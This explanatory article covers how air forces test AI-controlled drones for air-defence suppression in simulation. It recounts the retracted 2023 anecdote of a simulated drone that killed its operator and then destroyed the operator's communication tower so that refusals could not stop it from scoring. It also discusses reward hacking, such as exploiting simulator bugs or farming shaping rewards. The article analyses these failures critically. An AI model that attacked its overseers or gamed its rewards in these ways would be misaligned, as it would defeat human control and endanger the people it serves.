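# How air forces test AI drones in simulated strike and air-defence suppression missions

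## The mission, the kinds of test, and the 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

Air forces use simulation to train and test the software that flies armed drones before letting it control a real aircraft or weapon. One intended mission is the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying, jamming or deterring the radars and missiles that threaten aircraft. The typical target is a surface-to-air missile (SAM) site, which consists of the launchers, radars and control post of a ground-based air-defence unit.

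AI drone testing came to wide public attention in June 2023, when news outlets reported that an American drone had killed its own operator in a simulated mission to suppress air defences. The officer who told the story withdrew it almost at once, and the US Air Force denies running such a simulation. Governments classify much of the real work in this field and publish little of the rest, which is partly why the public came to know it through an anecdote told at a conference.

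### How a SEAD mission runs

The mission starts with finding the radar. A SAM site needs radar to detect aircraft and, in many systems, to guide its missiles. A working radar reveals its position to any aircraft with a suitable receiver, so its operators keep it off for as long as they can. From 1965, American "Wild Weasel" crews over Vietnam dealt with this by acting as bait. They flew where the operators would want to track them, then followed the radar's signal to its source.

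The attacker next tries to identify the source of the signal by comparing it with those of known radars and ruling out decoys, civilian radars and friendly units. Then somebody has to decide whether to attack. The site may be next to a hospital, fall outside the day's plan, or matter less than another site that will need the same missile an hour later. In the story told below, a human makes this decision.

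If the answer is yes, the aircraft can fire an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's own emissions, or drop an ordinary guided bomb. It can also jam the radar without destroying it, which is often enough when the aim is to get other aircraft past. Planners may want defences down across a whole theatre or only along a corridor for half an hour. The last step, assessing the result, is difficult because a radar that goes silent may have been destroyed or just switched off by its operator.

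Air forces care about suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) because most of their other missions depend on it. Control of the air gives a joint force "freedom of action", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Introduction to Counterair Operations* (2019), which also lists sophisticated air and missile defences among the things that rival powers are building. The war in Ukraine made the need for SEAD clearer. In *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Robinson and Bridgewater reported a speech by Air Marshal Johnny Stringer, then deputy commander of NATO's Air Command, who stressed the importance of SEAD and warned that an air force without access to the airspace should expect a "bloody attritional slog".

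In SEAD, some aircraft have to fly towards batteries built to shoot them down, and a drone can act as bait without a crew on board. If drones are cheap enough, an air force can send many at once and accept losses that it would never accept with pilots. Speakers at the same London summit made the general case for them. Koji Imaki, a retired Japanese general, described using drones to add numbers to a crewed fighter force at an affordable price. Lauren Knausenberger, the US Air Force's chief information officer, spoke of plans for 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets that are meant to fly with crewed fighters. In the summit report, neither speaker ties these aircraft to SEAD in particular, but the link is easy to infer.

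An enemy defending a missile site will also try to jam the drone's radio link to its operator, and even a working link adds delay. Both problems are further reasons to let the software act by itself. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, networked swarms could overwhelm a defender and become more effective with more autonomy, so commanders may come to see the operator in the loop as a hindrance. This is a journalist's forecast, and no test result supports it.

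### Learning from points

Much of this software learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent is the software that chooses actions in the simulated or real mission. The reward function is the rule that gives it points or penalties for what happens in training. For example, a designer might award 100 points for each destroyed SAM site and subtract one point for each minute in the air (these numbers are invented). At first the agent acts more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the agent to make actions that tended to come before high scores more likely. Over a very large number of attempts, the agent settles into behaviour with a high expected total. Training takes place on computers because it involves an enormous number of failures.

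This procedure gives the agent no information about what the designer wanted the points to stand for. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous systems, gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris. It played badly and ended up pausing the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Scharre said such surprises usually come from software that follows its instructions literally or finds a loophole in its rewards, and rarely from an agent with some higher understanding of its situation. By the same logic, an agent that earns points only for destroyed sites misses out on points whenever a human refuses an attack.

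### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated their software is. Under its Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a radar chosen by a pilot is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its software is far more sophisticated than that of an autonomous weapon that attacks any radar it detects in an area.

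A drone that finds and identifies SAM sites, then waits for a person to approve each one, seems semi-autonomous under these definitions, at least if approval counts as selecting the target. The 2023 story is alarming because it describes a supervised weapon attacking its operator, a target nobody selected.

### Constructive simulation, human players and flight

The word "simulation" covers at least two quite different things, and much of the coverage in 2023 ran them together.

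In a constructive simulation, computer models play all the aircraft, weapons and people. It can run far faster than real time and on many machines at once, so it suits reinforcement learning. In Robinson and Bridgewater's report, Jason Jones of Matrix Games, the company behind the professional wargame Command PE, described a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which Northrop Grumman paired the game with AI to search for the best mix of forces. Jones said the AI explored 200 quadrillion game states. That is a vendor's figure, and the project was about choosing forces, not flying drones, but people could not take part in any meaningful fraction of a search that large. The "operator" in such a test is also a model, a piece of code that answers yes or no and may have a position on the map.

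Simulation with human players puts real people at the controls of simulated equipment. One example is the RAF's Gladiator facility, which links simulators at different bases, though the RAF built it to train crews together rather than to test AI. Human players make tests of an AI agent more realistic because a real operator hesitates, misreads a display or approves too readily, while a coded operator does these things only if somebody thought to program them. People play in real time and get tired, so a study may have dozens of runs where a constructive simulation has millions.

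Flight tests run the software in an aircraft, with real sensors, real weather and a radio link that can drop out. They are slow and expensive, and testers take many safety precautions. At the time of the London summit, the US Air Force was preparing for larger-scale flight tests. The War Zone described Project VENOM, under which six F-16 fighters would fly and perform other tasks autonomously at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where XQ-58A Valkyrie drones were already supporting test programmes.

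### What Hamilton told the summit

Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton was close to that work. Eddins's interview *At Altitude*, for the Air Force's magazine, identifies him as commander of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin and the service's chief of AI test and operations. He was also an experimental test pilot on the F-35 and had directed the Air Force's AI programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robinson and Bridgewater add that he had helped develop the system that takes control of an F-16 to stop it flying into the ground, and that pilots resisted it at first.

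The Royal Aeronautical Society held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023, with just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Hamilton spoke about the benefits and hazards of weapons with more autonomy. Robinson and Bridgewater covered the event for the Society in a very long article. They described his talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. Saved copies of the article show the original wording, which the Society later corrected.

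In their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had a SEAD mission to identify and destroy SAM sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred outcome. When the drone identified a threat, the operator sometimes told it not to attack, "but it got its points by killing that threat". Hamilton said the drone then killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".

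Hamilton said the trainers then taught the system that killing the operator was bad and that it would lose points for doing so. He said it then began to destroy the communication tower that the operator used to send his refusals. Hamilton concluded that nobody can discuss artificial intelligence and autonomy without also discussing ethics.

Hamilton said, "We were training it in simulation", and the plain meaning of that sentence is that the Air Force had run a test. But his account, as quoted, lacks the details that would normally identify a test, including the date, the name of the simulator, the number of training runs and how often the behaviour appeared. The War Zone asked how the drone could strike without permission if it needed human permission before a lethal strike, why the designers docked points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks outright, for instance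 with a geographic limit, and what would have shut down the drone, or at least its weapons. Any real test report would have to answer these questions. The missing detail fits an illustration better than an experiment, though it proves little by itself, since officers often leave details out of public talks.

Hamilton also spoke of the system "realising" that the operator stood in its way, which is a loose description of reinforcement learning. An agent in training would not need to understand the operator's role. If attacks on the operator happened to be followed by higher scores, training would make such attacks more likely, much as it made the Tetris program more likely to press pause.

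### The correction and the denial

The talk drew wide attention only about a week later. According to a Channel 4 fact check, Vice News ran a headline on Thursday 1 June about a rogue drone that "kills" its operator, and the article received tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar stories. Channel 4 also pointed out that nobody had ever suggested a real person was harmed, which many readers missed.

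The Air Force's denial came first, that Thursday evening, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The title shows how quickly the story became confused, since Hamilton's example concerned an agent trained with points, not a system that generates text or images. The Irish Times (2023) carried the statement that Air Force spokeswoman Ann Stefanek had given to Insider. She said the Department of the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the colonel's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

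On Friday 2 June, the Society added a correction to its report and announced it in a social media post, which Aviacionline's *Oficial de la USAF niega que un dron controlado por una Inteligencia* reproduced. It also wrote to Vice, whose article had done most to spread the story. According to the correction, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke", and his story was a "thought experiment" that originated outside the military and explored what could plausibly happen. The correction also quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome is plausible. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, either in reality or in simulation.

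Stefanek also expanded her statement. In the version quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), she called the episode "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" and still described the comments as anecdotal and out of context.

These explanations are not fully consistent. If Hamilton's words were "taken out of context", the fault lies with those who repeated them, but his quoted sentences support the other explanation, that he "mis-spoke". An anecdote is also usually about something that happened, not a thought experiment. It is unclear where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton said it originated outside the military, but Full Fact could not establish where. Yet Michael Horowitz, the director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that it was an example of the Defense Department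 "taking safety seriously", which seemed to imply that the department had come up with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had at first assumed that Hamilton was describing officers around a table working through a "what if".

A determined sceptic could still doubt these denials. An officer who had disclosed an embarrassing test would have had good reason to retract the disclosure. The War Zone observed that the press office at Air Force headquarters might not know of an obscure test run entirely on computers at Eglin, and the test wing there had not answered its questions. Stefanek spoke only for the Department of the Air Force, so her statement does not cover tests run independently by a contractor or a university. Full Fact and Channel 4 both said they could not check every simulation that the US military or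 its partners may have run.

The case for doubting the official denial is weak. No document or second witness has emerged publicly to show that the test took place, and Hamilton, the only source for the story, says it did not. He oversaw AI testing for the US Air Force, so he was far better placed than a press office to know. Channel 4 rightly concluded that there was no evidence that the simulation had happened and strong evidence that it had not. No outsider has audited the denial, but it is the only account that anyone stands by.

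### What the episode is evidence of

The episode shows that Hamilton, a senior tester, thought this kind of failure plausible enough to warn a professional audience about it. He had already raised concerns about AI in a 2022 interview, quoted by The War Zone, in which he called it "very brittle", meaning easy to trick or manipulate, and wanted more insight into why software makes particular decisions. He later withdrew the story but maintained that the scenario is possible and that the Air Force has not tested for it, according to Tuquero (2023) in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, a fact check for PolitiFact.

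The specialists who spoke to DefenseScoop were more willing to accept the concern than the story itself. Scharre thought it a good thought experiment, because systems do sometimes behave in surprising ways and the military should anticipate them. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, linked it to what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the risk that a system does something its makers neither expected nor wanted. One of her first reactions was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". Shanahan, the most dismissive, did not believe that events could have unfolded as Hamilton described, and he was confident that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Outsiders seldom see that review process, and he gave no example of it catching such a fault.

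By Hamilton's own account, no one in the Air Force ran the experiment, so the episode provides no test result. A thought experiment can show that, on certain assumptions, an agent would score more by removing its operator, but not whether a learning algorithm would find that strategy, how often it would do so, or whether a competently built simulation would leave it available. It is wrong to claim either that the Air Force found such behaviour or that it looked for it and found nothing.

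Nothing published since appears to have changed this record. Hamilton has left the Air Force, and in a podcast interview with the aviation writer Steve Davies he discussed AI in combat aircraft, including how militaries test it through millions of simulations. One chapter of the episode is titled "Thought Exercise Presentation", which is consistent with his June 2023 correction but is only weak evidence for it.

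## How the simulated mission is built

Hamilton didn't name a simulator in his story, so nobody can say what his drone could detect, what it could attack or what ended a run. The builders of a real test have to decide all of this before the first run. Their choices determine what the agent can learn and limit what anyone can conclude from the results.

In the United States much of this work uses AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, a toolkit for building simulations. DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, describes it as government-owned software to which developers add their own modules in C++. The commander of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has made AFSIM mandatory for the laboratory's mission-level simulations, which cover a whole mission rather than a single component, according to CSIAC's *Air Force Research Laboratory Innovation*. AFRL's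 *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) calls it "DoD open source", which suggests that the code is open within the Department of Defense but not to the public. SAM Daily's *Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling for the Greater Enterprise* (2025) reproduces an Air Force request for bids on further development.

Researchers have used AFSIM for SEAD, though the public example is six years old. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the Air Force, connected AFSIM to open-source learning software. They trained agents on what they called "highly simplified" SEAD missions. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of the effect of a jammer or decoy on a SAM site.

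### The scenario

A scenario sets out the forces on each side, where they start, the terrain and the rules they fight under. In AFSIM, analysts write and run scenarios with a tool called Wizard. Outsiders see few of these scenarios because of classification. According to a description of the software by the contractor DCS Corp, a banner on the map displays the scenario's classification level.

The smallest useful SEAD scenario might have one strike aircraft, one jammer and one SAM site. Zhang and colleagues thought that trained algorithms should cope fairly easily with changes in the number and position of the units. They were much less sure how much computing it would take to train dozens of aircraft against dozens of SAM sites, which is closer to a real air-defence network.

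Terrain matters because hills hide low-flying aircraft from radar. An agent cannot learn to use this cover on a flat map, and a crude map may show valleys that do not exist.

Builders can enter rules of engagement as a filter that removes forbidden attacks from the agent's options, or as a penalty in the score, or they can leave them out. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to start, but winning a fight simulated without them is no evidence that an agent would hold back when the rules required it. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor (2026) studied simulated fights between pairs of aircraft flown by agents from AIR, a DARPA programme on air combat beyond visual range. They said more complex scenarios should include, among other things, varying rules of engagement and acceptable levels of risk.

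The simulated map also needs civilian objects. If every object is military, the agent will never bomb a hospital, but that isn't evidence of restraint. To test restraint, the builder has to put a hospital close to a surface-to-air missile site, let the drone's sensors sometimes confuse the two, and count how often the agent attacks the hospital.

### Aircraft, radars and weapons

AFSIM users assemble each aircraft or missile site from components, including sensors, weapons, radios and a "mover" that governs how it travels. AFRL's *AFSIM Space Capabilities* (2022) states that these models range from detailed physics to simple effects. The simplest radar model detects every aircraft within a set range, such as 100 km. A more detailed one calculates the strength of the echo, which falls with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal. It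 then allows for jamming, hills and the angle at which the aircraft faces the radar. A weapon model can be a single number, such as an 80% chance of a kill, or a calculation of the missile's flight from moment to moment.

AFSIM keeps the true state of the battle separate from what each unit perceives, which is especially relevant to SEAD. A sensor produces separate detections. Tracking algorithms join them into the estimated path of an object, correlation algorithms judge whether two sensors have found the same object, and fusion algorithms combine the estimates. Errors can enter at every stage, so a simulated drone may mistake a decoy for a launcher, or count a radar as destroyed when its crew has only switched it off. This separation is lost if the mission's builder carelessly gives the agent true positions. The agent would then learn to attack sites that no sensor had found, and would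 earn misleadingly high scores.

### The enemy

The designers also have to decide how the defenders behave. The traditional method is to interview experts and turn their knowledge into a script, often a decision tree or a set of states with rules for moving between them. A scripted SAM crew might keep its radar off until a neighbouring site reports an aircraft within 60 km, then switch it on, fire, and switch it off after 20 seconds (the numbers are invented).

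Scripts are quick to write and easy to check, but *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) describes the results as often unsatisfactory, because scripted opponents are predictable and do not adapt. Instructors who train pilots against them end up spending time controlling them by hand. The problem is worse for a learning agent. Over a million runs against the crew above, training would favour any tactic that exploits the 20-second rule, such as arriving in the twenty-first second, even though a real crew would change its habits after the first loss.

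An opponent that also learns would not follow a fixed pattern, but it may settle on tactics that no real crew would use, and it needs more computing power. People can also play the enemy, which is realistic but slow.

### What the agent receives and may do

At each step the simulator passes the agent a list of numbers, such as its position, speed, fuel, remaining missiles and sensor tracks. The agent returns an action, which may be as fine as a movement of the controls or as coarse as "jam track 3" or "fly to this point".

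The list of permitted actions matters for safety because a few lines of this kind determine whether Hamilton's scenario could arise in a given simulator. If the agent can attack any object on the map, and the builder has placed the operator and the communications tower on it, both are possible targets. If the agent can attack only tracks classified as SAM equipment, it could target the operator or the tower only through a classification error.

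Every run also needs a rule for when to stop. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024), a study of an uncrewed ground vehicle, uses a simple simulator with only three custom inputs: a maximum number of steps, a goal and the probability of an attack. A SEAD run would typically end when the sites are destroyed, the drone is lost or time runs out. The stopping rule also affects how the agent behaves. If the run stops as soon as the last site is destroyed, the agent has no reason to keep enough fuel to fly home.

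Finally, the simulator records each run, and AFSIM's Mystic tool can replay it so that analysts can see what led to a strange result. Analysts can't watch thousands of runs, so Li and Castor tried sorting them with software. They trained four kinds of model on 53 features of the runs, including distance between aircraft, altitude, speed and missiles left, to predict the winner and to pick out tactical errors and novel game plans. One model predicted the winner correctly 87.8% of the time just one minute into the run, and the best overall reached 91.7%. Such a tool could direct analysts to the surprising runs. However, the high accuracy after one minute may mean that the starting positions had largely decided these fights before the agents' tactics could make a difference.

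### Fast models and slow ones

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of runs, and detailed simulators are slow. In the simple simulator used in the ground vehicle study, a basic learning method completed 1,000 runs in one to two minutes, and a method using a neural network took about 23 minutes. In the realistic simulator, which operates in real time, a single run took one to two minutes. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take 17 to 33 hours on one machine, and a million would take from two to nearly four years. Air combat simulators need not run in real time, so the ratio will differ, but detailed simulators will still be slower than simple ones.

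The computation needed also depends on the number of units. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) compared AFSIM with the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. AFSIM generally performed better with five agents on each side, but with 20 on each side StarCraft II performed better as the number of actions per agent rose. The paper attributed this to AFSIM's greater detail. To avoid this problem, it described training agents in a much simpler simulator, built from logical rules, and then transferring the learned behaviour to AFSIM and StarCraft II.

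Better learning methods also help. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a system for generating and testing tactical plans, found that pure reinforcement learning took prohibitively long. Combining it with imitation learning, where the agent starts by copying examples, was more promising. Zhang and colleagues had already warned six years earlier that pure reinforcement learning can be inefficient and that builders must balance speed against accuracy.

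Engineers usually train agents on coarse models and save the detailed ones for the agents that perform best. Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School did this in their Have Remy project, though its agents had to evade missiles rather than attack SAM sites. Aerospace America reports that engineers made dozens of agents, ran them through simplified, randomised scenarios, and moved the best performers from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says the tools were a detailed F-16 simulator and Lockheed Martin's own simulation engine. The agents later flew on a modified F-16.

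Randomising means changing the simulated physics from run to run, for example the drag on the missile or the delay in the controls. An agent that does well across all the versions cannot have relied on any one version's exact values. One of the project's flight test engineers told Aerospace America that the hope is for the real world to fall within the range covered in training. That hope is sensible for quantities the builders know they are unsure about, but randomising does not prepare the agent for an effect they left out of every version.

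DARPA wants to avoid the trade-off between speed and accuracy. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* lists, as one of AIR's two technical aims, models that are both fast and accurate, capture uncertainty and improve as data comes in. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to work with DARPA on AI effort* reports a $4.6 million contract to make the government's baseline models faster and closer to how real systems perform, which implies that they fall short on both counts.

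### Golden Horde and its plays

Golden Horde, an AFRL programme, took a different approach to coordinated weapons and gave them far fewer actions to choose from. It modified small guided bombs to exchange data by radio after release and coordinate an attack. Its flight tests took place in the early 2020s, but they remain one of the better documented cases of American weapons choosing between actions in flight.

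AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* compares the method to American football. A "play" is an established group behaviour that switches on or off under predefined conditions, and a playbook is a collection of plays. Before launch, a human operator selects the targets or groups of targets, and the weapons receive a playbook and strict rules of engagement. The rules specify which actions the weapons can and cannot take, and what should happen if they find no acceptable option.

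After release, the bombs share what their sensors find, and the conditions determine which play they run. AFCEA's *Networked Munitions Take Flight* describes the second flight test, in which four bombs made contact with each other, identified a "pop-up" target that appeared during the mission and followed predetermined rules of engagement, all without human intervention in real time. AFRL still classes them as semi-autonomous because an operator had chosen the permitted targets in advance.

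A playbook is much easier to test than a trained agent because testers can list the plays, trigger each condition in simulation and check that the right behaviour follows. They still have to look for bad combinations, such as two bombs with different sensor pictures starting different plays. But each bomb is limited to the plays it has been given, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent with free control of its flight path may well do something that nobody has listed. The drawback is that the bombs can handle only situations that the playbook's writers foresaw.

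At the time of the first flight test, AFRL did not plan to field the technology on these particular bombs, according to *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies*, a release carried by MilitarySpot. The programme later turned to Colosseum, a digital test range. A notice quoted by Inside Defense describes it as a simulation environment with "digital twins", each pairing a real weapon with its virtual copy.

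Testing in Colosseum has three stages. In software-in-the-loop tests, the weapon's program runs against a simulated world on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the weapon's actual electronics receive simulated signals, which exposes problems such as a processor that is too slow. In the last stage, the algorithms fly on surrogate drones, which are cheaper and safer than the weapon itself. With the Defense Innovation Unit and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab, AFRL opened the range to competitions between outside developers, whose entries it called gladiators. AFRL's descriptions of the range do not give failure rates for the algorithms tested on it.

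### The Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots sit in simulated F-35 cockpits at Patuxent River in Maryland, is at the slow and detailed end. It is used for formal testing because live ranges cannot offer enough of the modern threats that the F-35 would face. In 2023 test crews completed 64 missions there, which allowed the F-35 to finish its initial operational tests, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* reports plans for sites with at least eight F-35 cockpits and crewed "Red Air", meaning people who fly the enemy aircraft.

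This environment now includes simulated drones. *F-35 pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026), a Navy announcement carried by Seapower in January, describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots worked with simulated versions of the Navy's own Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Navy called the demonstration a milestone in integrating the two, which is a claim about teamwork, not a measurement of how safe the drones' software is.

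The environment can quickly go out of date because every new version of the F-35's software needs a matching aircraft model. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) by the Pentagon's director of operational testing (DOT&E), reports that the next model was due at Patuxent River in late 2025 after limited checks, but without the verification and validation that operational testing requires. Formal accreditation was to follow early in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, and a second site in Nevada would have to wait until the summer of 2027. The programme planned to fund only two more model releases after that. The director recommended funding one for each new version of the aircraft's capabilities.

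### What accreditation certifies

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department, sets out three judgements for deciding whether to trust a simulator. Verification determines whether the simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use.

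Accreditation approves a simulator only for a "specific intended use". A simulator accredited to measure how well F-35 pilots survive against a certain missile is not approved for measuring how often a drone misidentifies its target, even if both tests use the same map and the same missile. Accreditation also doesn't approve the agent being tested, which can fail badly in a good simulator.

Who is responsible for validating a model depends on what it represents. Each service has final authority over models of its own forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over models of foreign forces, which in a SEAD test means the radars, the missiles and the behaviour of their crews. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain. The paperwork must record the version tested, the intended use, the data sources, the assumptions, the limitations and who made the decision.

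Stricter rules apply when simulation replaces required live data in an operational test, the stage where the military judges whether a system works under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) makes the operational test agency the accrediting authority, rather than the office buying the weapon. The agency sets the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Engineers then compare simulated results with live ones under matching conditions. They must not validate a model with the data they used to build or train it, since a model will naturally match data it was fitted to. Where live data does not exist, reports must discuss the simulator's results in the context of its limitations, and in some cases the lack of data may prevent accreditation.

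For major programmes under the director's oversight, a simulation must be accredited before the runs that supply test evidence, unless the director grants a waiver. The manual is worded to cover only simulations that supply such evidence. It therefore seems to exclude the fast simulator in which an agent trains, although the general instruction still applies there and calls for checking in proportion to the risk. As a result, an agent may be trained in a lightly checked simulator and then tested in a much more thoroughly checked one.

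### Where the simulated mission misleads

Threat models are the weakest part of the simulation because testers cannot take an enemy's missile battery and measure it. *Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025), a defence contractor's paper on airborne threats, points out that details on individual variants of these threats are limited and quickly become obsolete. There is no reason to expect air-defence radars to be easier to model. Combat records do not fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues noted that very few real missions have been flown against air defences compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded, so a model has almost no failures to learn from.

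Some errors in the intelligence do limited damage. Because of the fourth-power law, a radar with twice the power analysts assumed detects the same aircraft only about 19% farther away. Even so, a drone trained to turn back at 100 km would fly the last 19 km within the radar's range. An error about behaviour can be much worse. If analysts believe that a crew works alone when it takes data from a radar elsewhere, the drone may learn to treat a silent site as safe.

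Running more simulated missions cannot correct an error in the simulator itself, such as an inaccurate radar model. If an agent destroys its target in 80% of 10,000 simulated missions, the statistical error on that figure is about 0.4 percentage points, but this covers only random variation between runs. The manual on operational testing likewise notes that collecting more samples reduces random error but not systematic error.

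Faults in the simulator's code cause a different kind of false result, because agents tend to learn to exploit them during training. If a simulator checks only every tenth of a second whether a missile is within 20 metres of the drone, and the two close at 1,000 metres per second, the missile moves 100 metres relative to the drone between checks. The simulator then misses about 60% of direct hits, and it misses more if the drone flies faster towards the missile. An agent rewarded for surviving would probably learn to do this, and its high survival rate in simulation would not carry over to real missiles.

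No confirmed case of this from a SEAD simulator appears to be public, but much of the work is classified, so that is weak evidence that none exists. The best defence is to run the trained agent in a second, independently written simulator, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Have Remy's promotion from one level of fidelity to the next provides some of this protection. The manual also suggests comparison with high-fidelity models, sensitivity analysis and expert review where live data is missing. But two simulators with entirely different code can still use the same intelligence estimate of the enemy's radar, and if that estimate is wrong, comparing them won't reveal the error.

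The human operator is the part that builders can most easily leave out. A fast training run may have no operator, or may represent one as a fixed probability of refusal and a fixed delay. If the scripted operator always answers correctly after two seconds, the quality and speed of human control are assumptions built into the test, so the test cannot measure them. Builders can use real people instead, since AFSIM's Warlock program lets them take part in real time. The manual on operational testing lists operator activities among the events that a simulated mission should include when several systems work together. Even the Joint Simulation Environment does not solve the problem by itself, because a pilot in an F-35 cockpit who is occupied with surviving is a poor substitute for an operator on the ground whose job is to approve or refuse each strike.

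## What the software is rewarded for

The reward function turns the events of a simulated mission into points. Whoever writes it decides how many points to add for a destroyed radar, how many to subtract for a lost drone, and which events don't affect the score.

### Points for the outcome

The simplest reward, called a terminal reward, is given only at the end of a run. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), a paper on simulated fights beyond visual range, uses a terminal reward of 1,000 points for a victory, minus 1,000 for a defeat and zero for any other ending.

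Even a simple rule that awards 1,000 points for a win and deducts 1,000 for a loss contains a judgement about risk. An agent that wins with probability p and otherwise loses can expect 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) points, which is above zero whenever p is above one half. If the agent can get a draw, worth zero points, by staying away, training will still favour a fight with a 51% chance of winning. A commander with few aircraft might want much better odds. If the rule deducted 3,000 points for a defeat, the agent would need a 75% chance of winning to break even.

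The same is true of SEAD. If a destroyed SAM site earns 100 points and a lost drone deducts 50 (again, invented numbers), the agent comes out ahead as long as it loses fewer than two drones per site. If a lost drone deducts 300, the agent has to destroy more than three sites for each drone it loses to come out ahead. The penalty sets an exchange rate between drones and missile sites, though a programmer may choose it without thinking of it that way.

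Most learning methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step of delay. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in a contest of simulated dogfights. The agent made 50 control decisions a second, with γ set at 0.99. A point scored ten seconds later was 500 steps away, so it counted for less than 1% of its full value (0.99^500 is about 0.007). That may be fine for a gunfight. But if a SEAD agent had the same settings and its bomb hit a hospital 30 seconds after release, the penalty would be discounted to less than a millionth of its full value. For the penalty to affect the agent's decision, the designer would have to apply it at the moment of release, or use a higher γ or longer steps.

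Terminal rewards are also sparse. An untrained agent almost never wins, so its early runs nearly all get the same score and give the training program little information for improving the agent. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* warns that relying on terminal rewards alone often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable.

Luck adds noise to the reward. A missile with an 80% chance of hitting will miss one time in five, and the agent then gets nothing for a good shot. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, proposes a reward based on the expected outcome, which would give this shot 0.8 points every time. The same idea could apply to harm, so that the agent would lose points for a reckless shot near a hospital even if the missile missed the building. But the agent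 would then learn from the simulator's estimate of the odds, including any error in it.

### Shaping, and when it is harmless

Developers usually deal with sparse rewards through reward shaping, which adds small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. In the 2026 paper on cooperative combat, the software earns extra points for keeping the aircraft's nose towards the enemy at a useful distance, and loses points when a missile is approaching.

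An agent may collect the small rewards and neglect the mission. Suppose a drone earns one point for every kilometre it flies towards a SAM site and loses nothing when it flies away. It can fly 10 km in and 10 km out repeatedly, earning 10 points a lap. If destroying the site is worth 100 points, the drone earns as much in ten laps, and it can keep earning points until its fuel runs out.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how a designer can add rewards without changing which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best for the agent. The designer picks any function Φ that gives a number to each state of the mission. Whenever the mission moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards.

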